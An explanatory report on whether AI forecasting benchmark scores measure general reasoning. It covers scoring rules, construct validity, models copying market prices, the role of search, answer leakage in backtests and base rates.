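# Does forecasting accuracy measure general reasoning in AI systems?

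## What a forecasting score is, and the claim that it measures general reasoning

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as an election result or next month's inflation figure, and later checking them against what happened. Tournaments measure this skill by having many people answer the same questions and ranking them once the outcomes are known. In the American tournaments of the early 2010s, a small group of entrants repeatedly ranked at the top, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues named them superforecasters. According to a 2015 study summarised by the Hindustan Times, they could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

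Since about 2022, researchers have put such questions to large language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT. Early models did poorly. By late 2026, the best AI systems score about as well as strong human forecasters on several public tests, and many researchers see those scores as evidence of general reasoning, a much broader ability than prediction. Most AI tests become less useful over time because their questions and answers end up in the text used to train later models. Questions about future events, such as next month's inflation figure, avoid this problem because the answers don't exist yet. Forecasts can also be scored against what happens, so no one has to grade the answers. Whether the scores are evidence of general reasoning depends on what goes into them.

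### From a question to a score

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) includes a question from a forecasting round of 28 September 2025 on whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over the 360 days before the round. The question is deliberately worded so that its answer can be checked. A conflict database, ACLED, supplies the count, the dates are fixed, and anyone can compute the threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* has a good example of why this matters. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" leaves room for argument afterwards, which can be avoided by asking whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

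A language model receives the riots question with a recent value of the series and answers with a probability. When the window closes, a program reads the ACLED count and records the outcome as 1 if there were more riots than the average and 0 otherwise. The Brier score for the question is (f − o)², the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if riots exceeded the average and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's result is the average over many questions.

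| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f, their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when f equals p, so their expected score is lowest when they state their actual belief. Someone who believes 80% can expect a score of 0.16 if they state 80%, 0.20 if they state 100%, and 0.25 if they state 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

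The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecast. A perfect forecaster still expects a score of 0.25 on a fair coin toss and about 0.02 on an event with a 98% chance. Raw averages therefore depend heavily on which questions a forecaster answered, and a 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less skill than a 0.20 on hard ones. Bastani and colleagues correct for this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For questions taken from prediction markets, they judge difficulty by how poorly the market price predicted the outcome. For the rest, they fit a statistical model that estimates one constant for each question and one for each forecaster. Since March 2026 the public leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The conversion takes the square root of the adjusted score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies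 by 100, which leaves the rankings unchanged.

Suppose a forecaster faces ten events of a kind that happens 80% of the time, and knows only that frequency (the base rate). The forecaster gives each event an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. The average Brier score is 0.16, comfortably better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given 80% do happen 80% of the time. But the forecaster shows no discrimination, because every event got the same number and the forecaster had no idea which two wouldn't happen. A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination into one number, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

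### ForecastBench and FutureEval

The riots question comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute and introduced in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every two weeks the institute issues a new set of questions, now 500 at a time, split evenly between market questions and dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), where people bet or post probabilities; one asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Dataset questions are generated by a program that fills templates from five sources, among them ACLED, the economic database FRED and Yahoo Finance, and their horizons range from a week to ten years. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the two kinds. A Baseline leaderboard lists models as released,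 without tools. A Tournament leaderboard allows anything, which in practice means a scaffold. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a scaffold as a program that leads a model through a long research process with prompts and tools. To compare models with people, the institute gave 200 questions to members of the public and to superforecasters.

FutureEval is the equivalent at Metaculus, a forecasting platform with a large community of amateurs and a small group of "Pro Forecasters" it picks for their track record. Metaculus (2026) launched it in February with three components. On the Model Leaderboard, major models answer Metaculus questions with the same standard prompt, so their results can be compared directly. In the Bot Tournaments, outside developers enter their own systems for $175,000 a year in prizes. The Human Baselines are the forecasts of the community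 and of the Pros, who answer a subset of the tournament questions each season. To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus uses a logarithmic formula instead of the Brier score. On a question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' probability, so zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better.

### Where AI forecasters stand

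When ForecastBench opened in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat every language model, and the best models did about as well as the median answer in a survey of the general public. By autumn 2025 the public median had dropped to 22nd place. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

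In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leader was a scaffold by the company Cassi AI, which generates sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also outranked the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about four times in ten. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results could mean that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters,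 or that there were too few questions to show a difference.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares them with 2026 systems through a statistical chain that it acknowledges "grows less reliable over time". The confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous but detailed reanalysis with published code, reports that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Their market score is based on the 57 of their market questions that have since resolved, whereas some AI entries have answered more than 3,000 questions.

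Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake, objected within days. *Not So Fast* mainly complains that the human data are old. It adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise as news comes in. It also disputes the idea that market questions call for judgment about one-off events. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and a sports or climate database helps a great deal with both.

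Values on the published index can't be compared across months, though comparisons on the same day still hold. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the leaderboard had them behind, at 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts. According to Dominus, their adjusted score had not changed either, but the constant that converts it into an index had risen by 36.9% because the pool of questions had become harder.

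The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint that the previous round is old. No results appear to have come out by early December.

Live contests avoid the problem of old human data, and their results support the same conclusion. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winner and told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. The newspaper notes that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over years.

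The result is closer against Metaculus' hand-picked Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against ten Pros, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. If the Pros gave 50% to the outcome that occurred on a yes/no question, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 41%, and −0.26 would mean they gave it 49.9%. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places, but the number of Pros in the top ten fell from nine in spring to six in summer.

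Some sceptics have changed their minds in response to these results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. As of late 2026, AI systems appear to be roughly as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but the data don't yet show a clear AI lead over the best of them.

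### What it would take to measure reasoning

Forecasting scores directly sample a system's forecasting, so they need further justification only when someone treats them as a sign of something else, such as general reasoning. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, with tests of intelligence and anxiety. They call the standard such tests must meet construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

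Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of this idea in 1955, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. No single observation settles who is more anxious or more intelligent, so a test of either quality can't be checked directly. The tester has to write down a theory of what should and shouldn't correlate with the quality and what should raise or lower it, then see whether scores behave as the theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl called these expected relations a nomological network. If a forecasting score measures reasoning, for instance, it should rise when a model gets more time to think and should not collapse when the model can't see a market price.

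Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a procedure in 1959. A test should agree with other tests of the same quality that use quite different methods (convergent evidence), and agree less with tests of other qualities, even those that share its format (discriminant evidence). People often forget to check for discriminant evidence. If forecasting scores correlated as strongly with tests of factual recall as with tests of reasoning, a high correlation with the reasoning tests would be little evidence that forecasting measures reasoning in particular.

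From the 1980s onwards, Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test score, not of the test itself. The same test can be valid for choosing a forecaster but invalid for ranking general intelligence. He said a test can go wrong by missing part of the quality it is meant to measure or by picking up something unrelated. He also asked for evidence on whether people who do well reach their answers in the way the tester intended. For example, a pupil who copies from a gifted neighbour can get a high mark on a good exam, but that mark doesn't measure the pupil's own ability.

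AI researchers have recently begun to apply these standards to their own tests. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that do very well on established reasoning benchmarks but struggle with tasks in invented languages. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that many benchmarks have not been shown to require the capability they are named after. Earlier work had found that controlled changes to school mathematics problems could lower strong scores. Different kinds of evidence can also conflict, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks for frontier AI.

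People use "forecasting score" to mean at least three different things, so the term needs defining before we can ask whether such a score measures general reasoning.

In the statistical sense, general reasoning means a general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single dimension accounts for much of the pattern. If AI models show something similar, a forecasting score might be a good proxy for that dimension. The evidence for this would be correlation across many models and many tests. Bastani and colleagues seem to have this sense in mind when they call forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence".

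Other people use "general reasoning" to mean sound inference about unfamiliar problems, where the reasoner has no similar cases to draw on. Forecasting questions vary widely in subject, which makes them look like a promising test, but they vary much less in form. Predicting whether a published data series will be higher in 90 days is the same problem for riots as for bond yields, so a system could answer thousands of these questions without meeting anything new.

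The meaning of "general reasoning" closest to forecasting is weighing evidence under uncertainty, such as deciding how far a single poll, or a report that contradicts an earlier one, should move a probability. A Brier score comes close to measuring this directly if the forecasters being compared had the same information and base rates and were equally well calibrated, because the remaining difference between their scores then comes from judgment. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) uses a similar but broader meaning. It equates "real reasoning" with information retrieval, world modelling and judgment under uncertainty, though many people would call information retrieval research rather than reasoning.

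A system can have one of these abilities without the others. It may judge well how much weight to give a poll but be very bad at proving theorems, so evidence for the claim under one meaning of "general reasoning" does not automatically support it under the others.

### The argument from accuracy to reasoning

Set out in steps, the case for reading forecasting scores as a measure of general reasoning runs like this:

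1. Forecasting a wide range of events requires reasoning.
2. Nobody can memorise the answers, because they do not exist yet.
3. Differences in score therefore reflect differences in reasoning.
4. That ability carries over to questions that cannot be scored.

The people who run ForecastBench come close to stating the first three. Bastani and colleagues write that accurate forecasting requires gathering and synthesising information, causal reasoning and probabilistic thinking, and that accurate predictions signal genuine capability because future outcomes cannot be in any training set. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the paper that introduces the live forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, starts from the same concern about contaminated tests and proposes forecasting as a new way to evaluate the "intelligence" of language models. The organisers of *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a workshop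 at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, write that people often view forecasting as "a hallmark of sophisticated intelligence". These three sources are not independent, because Ezra Karger, the lead author of the ForecastBench paper, helped organise the workshop, and the workshop's hackathon used Prophet Arena's leaderboard.

None of them states the last step explicitly, but calling the ability "general" depends on it, because an ability limited to the kinds of questions that are scored would be a skill at a certain type of question.

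Some forecasting questions require reasoning, but it is doubtful that others do, and proponents of forecasting as a test of reasoning partly concede this. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, says that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these involve looking up data and establishing base rates. One dataset question from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record 30 days later. "Probably, since records rarely fall in any given month" is close to the best answer available, and it takes very little thought. The dispute is therefore over how much of a question set can be answered with so little reasoning.

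The claim about memorisation is the least contested, and it holds for live questions because their answers do not exist when the system makes its forecast. It does not hold for backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened while its developers try to withhold later information. In spring 2026 Metaculus dismissed outside claims of parity because they all relied on backtests. Even where the claim about memorisation holds, it rules out only recalling a stored answer, and other shortcuts remain possible.

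The shortcut people argue about most is copying the market price. On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, the institute includes the current price in the prompts of models it runs itself. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the top model, mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact figure. It scored well because markets are accurate. A good score earned by copying is weak evidence of reasoning, so this bears directly on the inference from score differences to reasoning differences, the most disputed of the four steps. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement left open whether the leading systems still copy prices.

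Dominus tried to measure how much seeing the market price helps. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models on average did slightly worse than the forecast they were given. Of all 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the price shown, and none scored significantly above it after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price on an uncorrected test, which Dominus defends using because others had singled out these two in advance. As Dominus says, the analysis can't show that any particular entry copied the price, because a good forecast may be close to the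 market anyway. It does show that most of the differences between entries on the market half of the benchmark come from how well or badly they used the price.

The same doubt arises where no price is involved. The paper on Prophet Arena lists the main weaknesses of frontier models as inaccurate recall of events, misunderstanding of data sources, and slowness in absorbing information as the outcome nears. A model could raise its score by improving its recall and its reading of sources without reasoning any better about what the evidence implies. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compares several strong systems with a simple baseline on 400 backtested ForecastBench questions. The baseline used no language model, only the crowd's estimate for market questions and past frequencies for dataset questions. Only the paper's own method beat it by a significant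 margin. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tests whether agents forecast events "with valid reasoning", which makes sense only if a forecast can be correct without it.

However, the gains since 2024 are too large and too broad for copying to explain. FutureEval's organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and the bots still nearly matched the Pros. These systems have improved a lot, but an overall score cannot show how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning rather than better search or calibration.

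Even enthusiasts treat it as unknown whether forecasting skill carries over to questions without a score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, assumes that AI forecasters match or beat top humans on traditional questions, and asks how quickly that success declines on questions about the effects of a policy, AI progress itself, and events decades away. In one early test, about a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. The researchers the blog's author spoke to expect that gap to close gradually, but would not guess whether current systems are better or worse at such questions than an average smart person.

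## Access to information: how much of the score comes from finding the news

In a question dated 1 July 2026, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics settled the question on 13 August. A model with no access to news can still use what it learned in training, such as how much quarterly growth usually moves. A model with a search tool can add any monthly figures and business surveys published by the end of June. In a badly run test, the model may also look up the answer on a page updated after 13 August.

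A forecasting score reflects stored knowledge, retrieved information and leakage as well as reasoning. Two systems that reason equally well will score differently if only one found the relevant survey. Leakage is a fault in the test, but people disagree about whether retrieved information should count, because finding the right survey takes some skill.

### Whether searching well counts as reasoning

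Someone forecasting a central bank's next decision has to work out which figures the committee watches, notice when a newer report contradicts an older one, and decide when to stop looking. Most people would call that reasoning. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental support for this view. It compared a model that chose its searches one at a time with the same model writing three queries at the start. Choosing one at a time gave better scores with both search providers tested, 0.1140 against 0.1174 and 0.1182 against 0.1217 (lower is better). The differences are small, and the model choosing one at a time could also search more, which may explain part of the gain. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) treats the choice between retrieving, reasoning and deferring to an outside estimate as a separate behaviour to measure.

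However, search results also depend on factors other than reasoning, such as which search company the developer pays and how many pages the model's budget allows it to read. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Prophet Arena gives every model the same material so that differences in score reflect reasoning and calibration instead of retrieval.

If general reasoning means weighing evidence, differences in search make it harder to measure. Metaculus' broader meaning includes deciding what to look for, but not having a better news archive. To separate reasoning from access to information, researchers have run experiments that change the information a model gets while keeping the model the same.

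### Taking search away

The AIA Forecaster comes from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, research a question independently and each give a probability. A supervising model then looks for points of disagreement, searches for evidence on them and produces a single probability. Finally, a formula moves that probability away from 50% as a calibration correction.

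On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system without its supervisor and final formula scored 0.1230 with no search and 0.1140 with the best search set-up, an improvement of 7%. The weakest search set-up, which used three queries fixed in advance, scored 0.1217, barely better than no search. Alur and colleagues recount that in ForecastBench's first runs, the best system did not search, and adding a news pipeline made forecasts less accurate. Those runs also used queries fixed in advance, which helps explain the result and makes it better evidence against that kind of search than against news.

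The most quoted figure, that removing search makes forecasts 3.6 times worse, comes from a live test by Alur and colleagues. On each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they sampled 250 open questions from a prediction market and hid the prices from their system. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it.

The ratio is correct but easy to misread. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, and about the same as giving 60% to the wrong outcome on every question. The model was often confident and wrong, probably because its knowledge was out of date, so the 0.3609 can't be treated as what it achieves by reasoning alone, with search supplying the rest. OpenAI gave o3's knowledge cutoff as May 2024, more than a year before the questions. The sample also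 favoured questions on which fresh news matters, since only markets that closed within eleven days of the first sampling counted.

The team also tested 1,750 markets that were still open. These had no outcomes yet, so it measured the squared distance between the forecasts and the market price. The distance was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without, or 1.7 times as large. Closeness to the market price is only a proxy for accuracy, but the sample is much larger. Together, the three comparisons suggest that search helps a great deal on some questions and little on others, so no single ratio describes its value.

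In newer models, too, the benefit of retrieval depends on the questions. Wang and colleagues built a backtest, FABench, with 287 questions all dated 1 July 2026, and tested eight recent models on it in four conditions: no tools, an archive of older pages, screened web search, and both together. Retrieval raised every model's Brier Index, by 3.4 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, at 55.0, and tools raised its score by only 2.4 points. In Brier scores, that is a change from about 0.20 to about 0.18, so even without tools the model had roughly 70% of its advantage over always answering 50%. That 70% reflects a mix of past frequencies, stored facts and reasoning.

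Opus read less than one page per question. Across the eight models, those that read more pages per question generally gained more from retrieval (a rank correlation of 0.83), while accuracy without tools was nearly unrelated to the gain (0.24). Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most, gained the most, and rose into the leading group. A ranking from this test therefore depends partly on how much research each model tends to do. The software used to run the models may also affect the results, since the OpenAI models and Claude ran in their makers' own coding tools and the others ran in a program that Wang and colleagues wrote. With only eight models, the correlations are rough.

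### What a scaffold adds

The AIA results show roughly where one scaffold's gains came from. The score improved from 0.1230 with no search to 0.1076 for the finished system. Search accounts for a little under 60% of that gain, and the supervisor and the final formula account for the rest. Averaging ten runs of the searching model improved its score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140, a gain about half as large as the one from search. Averaging cancels some of the randomness in the model's answers without giving it new facts or better arguments.

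In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question on its peer score, which compares forecasters on the same questions. Frontier models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold as a whole improves scores by as much as about nine months of model progress. At that rate, the five bots' leads ranged from under six months of progress to about twelve. These bots were the best of a larger field, and some of their lead was probably luck, so an average scaffold would help less.

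Even so, a leaderboard doesn't rank models by reasoning alone, because the same model can gain most of a year's progress when its developer searches more sources and averages more answers. In a survey of 39 of the bot makers, those who used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), although they may also have been more careful in other ways.

### Giving every model the same evidence

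Removing search shows how much a system depends on it. To compare the models themselves, researchers can hand all of them the same evidence.

Prophet Arena tests models on live questions. For each event, a single search agent based on GPT-4o collects news items, and every model receives the same collection along with the latest market prices and trading volumes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports results for 1,367 events. Sharing the same news removes differences in search, but a model can do well by relying on the market price without weighing any of the news. Alur and colleagues consider search the most important part of forecasting, and they object that supplying the news makes the task much easier than real forecasting.

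Bench to the Future, a 2025 backtest, lets agents search only a stored collection of web pages, which keeps the evidence the same from run to run. However, a live Google search determines the order of the results, so pages that became important later can rise to the top. The benchmark's successor, BTF-2, collects pages while each question is still open. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires planning each new set in advance.

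*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tests models on saved search results. Every two days from 14 September 2026, the developers sent the same kinds of query about 150 open prediction-market questions to four commercial search services and saved the results. Once the questions had settled, models read the saved results in order and made forecasts. The results could not contain later information, because the services answered before the outcomes existed. The developers also removed items that showed a question's own market price.

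Without evidence, none of the models did better than always answering 50%. With evidence, they all improved, two significantly. The table gives the Brier scores for these results and the earlier ones. Each row uses different questions, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Test and model | No retrieved evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 questions, o3 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
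| 64 live markets, August 2025, o3 | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.20 | about 0.18 |
| ForecastGym, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| ForecastGym, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |

ForecastGym excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, so its questions are uncertain by design and background knowledge helps less. ForecastBench has many questions that a forecaster can answer fairly well from past frequencies.

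Given identical evidence, three of the four main models scored 0.217, 0.218 and 0.220 (lower is better), and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244. The market price scored 0.176, better than all of them. When the developers kept the model fixed as Gemini 3.8 Flash and changed the search service, its score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255. That spread of 0.043 is larger than the 0.027 between the models, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the evidence can matter as much as the model.

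That comparison depends on two outliers. Most of the spread between services comes from Serper, and the other three are within 0.006 of each other. Most of the spread between models comes from Claude Sonnet 5, and the other three are within 0.003. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that using one poor search service can hurt accuracy more than choosing any of these models over another. It also fits Metaculus's finding that no search provider had a consistent advantage over three seasons of tournaments.

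The order of the models also changed when all four forecast from a different service's results, with three of the six pairs swapping places. But three of the four models were practically tied to begin with, and only Claude Sonnet 5 improved significantly. FABench has stronger evidence that research habits can change a ranking.

Tao and colleagues also took the 111 forecasts with the largest gaps between the models and the market and had Gemini, which had access to the outcomes, trace each gap to a cause. Missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading information. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. In one case of misreading, the question needed more than 225 ships to use the Panama Canal in a week. Every model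 read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the chance between 43% and 60%, compared with 6% for the market.

A judge that knows the outcome can easily pick out a fact that would have helped, so the method probably exaggerates the role of missing information. ForecastGym's design also increases that role, because its models can't search for what is missing. FABench's agents can search, and Wang and colleagues found that they made errors in handling evidence, such as trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements. Agents with search also did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions.

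### When the answer leaks into the test

Live questions take weeks or months to settle, so developers rely heavily on backtests. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a dilemma in designing these tests. An agent with access to the live web can look up the outcome instead of forecasting it, but limiting the agent to a small stored collection of documents makes the test unlike the conditions in which people would use it.

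The choice of questions can leak answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that it is 2025 and that the test includes only settled questions can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. For reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting.

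Search engines leak later information because web pages change while their listed dates stay the same. Even an unchanged old page can reveal later events by being ranked first. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, though most of the world had not heard of it then.

A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 when the prompt gave its cutoff as November. Paleka and colleagues note that it may have guessed the date from earlier reports of a planned visit. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not reliably fix the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend they didn't know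 the outcome.

To measure how much leaked search results can improve a score, ForecastGym repeated the original searches for 60 of its questions after they had settled, with the search services' date filters on. Exa's results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions, and Tavily's did so for 60%. Gemini scored 0.080 with the Exa results and 0.137 with the Tavily results, where lower is better. It had scored 0.224 with what Tavily returned while the questions were still open.

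Alur and colleagues report a much smaller problem in their backtest. They estimate that 1.65% of search results contained later information, and dropping every suspicious response changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Part of the difference may arise because ForecastGym has many questions about matches and review scores, where a page that previews an event often reports the result later.

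One of their own comparisons shows how leaked information can distort a ranking. On a separate set of market questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, well ahead of o3 at 0.1242 (lower is better), and looked like the best forecaster available. The team then checked its searches and found that about 17% had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions. If leakage helped every model equally, a backtest might still rank them correctly, but here gpt-oss-120b came out on top because it was better at finding the leaks.

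Newer backtests do more to keep out information published after the forecast date. *FutureSim* (2026) has agents search a fixed collection of 7.36 million news articles, after its developers found faults in the date filters of search services. FABench adds a reviewing model that is shown neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether a page's text was public before the forecast date. It withheld 16% of the roughly 300,000 pages it checked. One weakness remains in FABench, because the writers of some questions in its first set could see the outcomes.

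### The market price as information

A prediction-market price reflects what many traders have read, so a system that sees the price gets much of the news without searching for it. Alur and colleagues measured this effect on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets by turning the system's access to search and to the price on and off separately.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
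| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Showing the model the market price closed about 42% of the gap in score between forecasting without search and forecasting with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 0.096, so the model without search made a good forecast worse by changing it. A benchmark that shows every system the price will understate how much search matters. It will also overstate the ability of weak systems, which would do much worse on questions that have no market.

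Dominus used the same idea in August 2026 to recompute ForecastBench's market scores. The benchmark's difficulty adjustment subtracts the market's own squared error from each forecast's squared error, so a system that submitted the market price would get an adjusted score of zero. Dominus proposes marking that score on the leaderboard as a "copier line".

Copying the market price gives two baselines, because the prompt contains the price from ten days before forecasts are due, while the scoring uses the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767 (lower is better). On the Brier Index, where higher is better, copying the older price would score 70.93 and copying the newer one 72.26.

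The distinction weakens the post's best-known claim, that 442 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. The test uses adjusted scores, so it compares entries with the due-date price, which is more recent than the one in their prompts. An entry that copied the price from its prompt would trail the due-date price by about 0.0076 on average, which could count as a significant loss over thousands of questions. So probably fewer than 442 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. In a simpler comparison in the same post, without a significance test, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below the 70.93 line.

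The broader conclusion still holds, because three quarters of the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying. The error also strengthens the case for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, since both beat the harder benchmark. The superforecasters could also see the older price, and some of their written explanations refer to it.

Dominus also says that no participant saw the due-date price. The prompt did not include it, but a system with web access could look it up on the day it forecasts, as the post acknowledges elsewhere. Such a system could score 72.26 by submitting that price unchanged. A system might also beat the older price just by reading ten days of news, without weighing any of it better than the traders did.

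Paleka and colleagues recommend that ambitious benchmarks measure a system's edge over the crowd, so the system can be shown the market price. Results conflict on whether such an edge exists. On 1,610 questions from busier markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 against the market's 0.111 (lower is better), but a blend of the two with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. That suggests the system's forecasts reflected information or inferences that the market price did not. In ForecastGym, a blend with only a fifth of the weight on the models' average scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. When the developers showed Gemini the price, the gap between its forecasts and the market's shrank by about half and its score improved, but it still did worse than the market.

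The AIA result comes from a backtest, where even a little leakage would look like extra insight. ForecastGym's evidence can't leak this way, but its 144 settled questions are too few to rule out a small contribution from the models.

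## Base rates and trends: how far past frequencies alone can go

A forecaster who reads no news can still do well by asking how often similar things have happened before. This frequency is called the base rate, and the past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. Two other simple rules also rely only on the past. Persistence assumes that nothing will change. Extending a trend assumes that the latest change will continue, which can go badly wrong when growth is fast.

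Bastani and colleagues give the example of a question on whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of 30-year expected inflation will be higher on 28 September 2026 than a year earlier. A base-rate forecaster answers with the share of past twelve-month periods that ended with a rise. Persistence helps little here because it predicts that the rate will stay where it is, and the question asks which way it will move. On the question about Summer McIntosh's world record, however, persistence leads to a confident yes. ForecastBench's prompt names the current record holder, so a model can apply persistence without looking anything up.

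### How a low score can come from one number

As an earlier example showed, a forecaster who gives 80% to every event of a kind that happens 80% of the time scores 0.16. If 20% of the questions in a set resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 20% to all of them also scores 0.16 (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04), without knowing anything about any particular question. In general, always answering the base rate b scores b(1 − b), so the rarer the event, the better the score. At a base rate of 5%, the score is below 0.05.

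A skill score corrects for this by measuring a forecaster against a reference forecast. The usual version, the Brier skill score, is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the reference, and negative for one who does worse.

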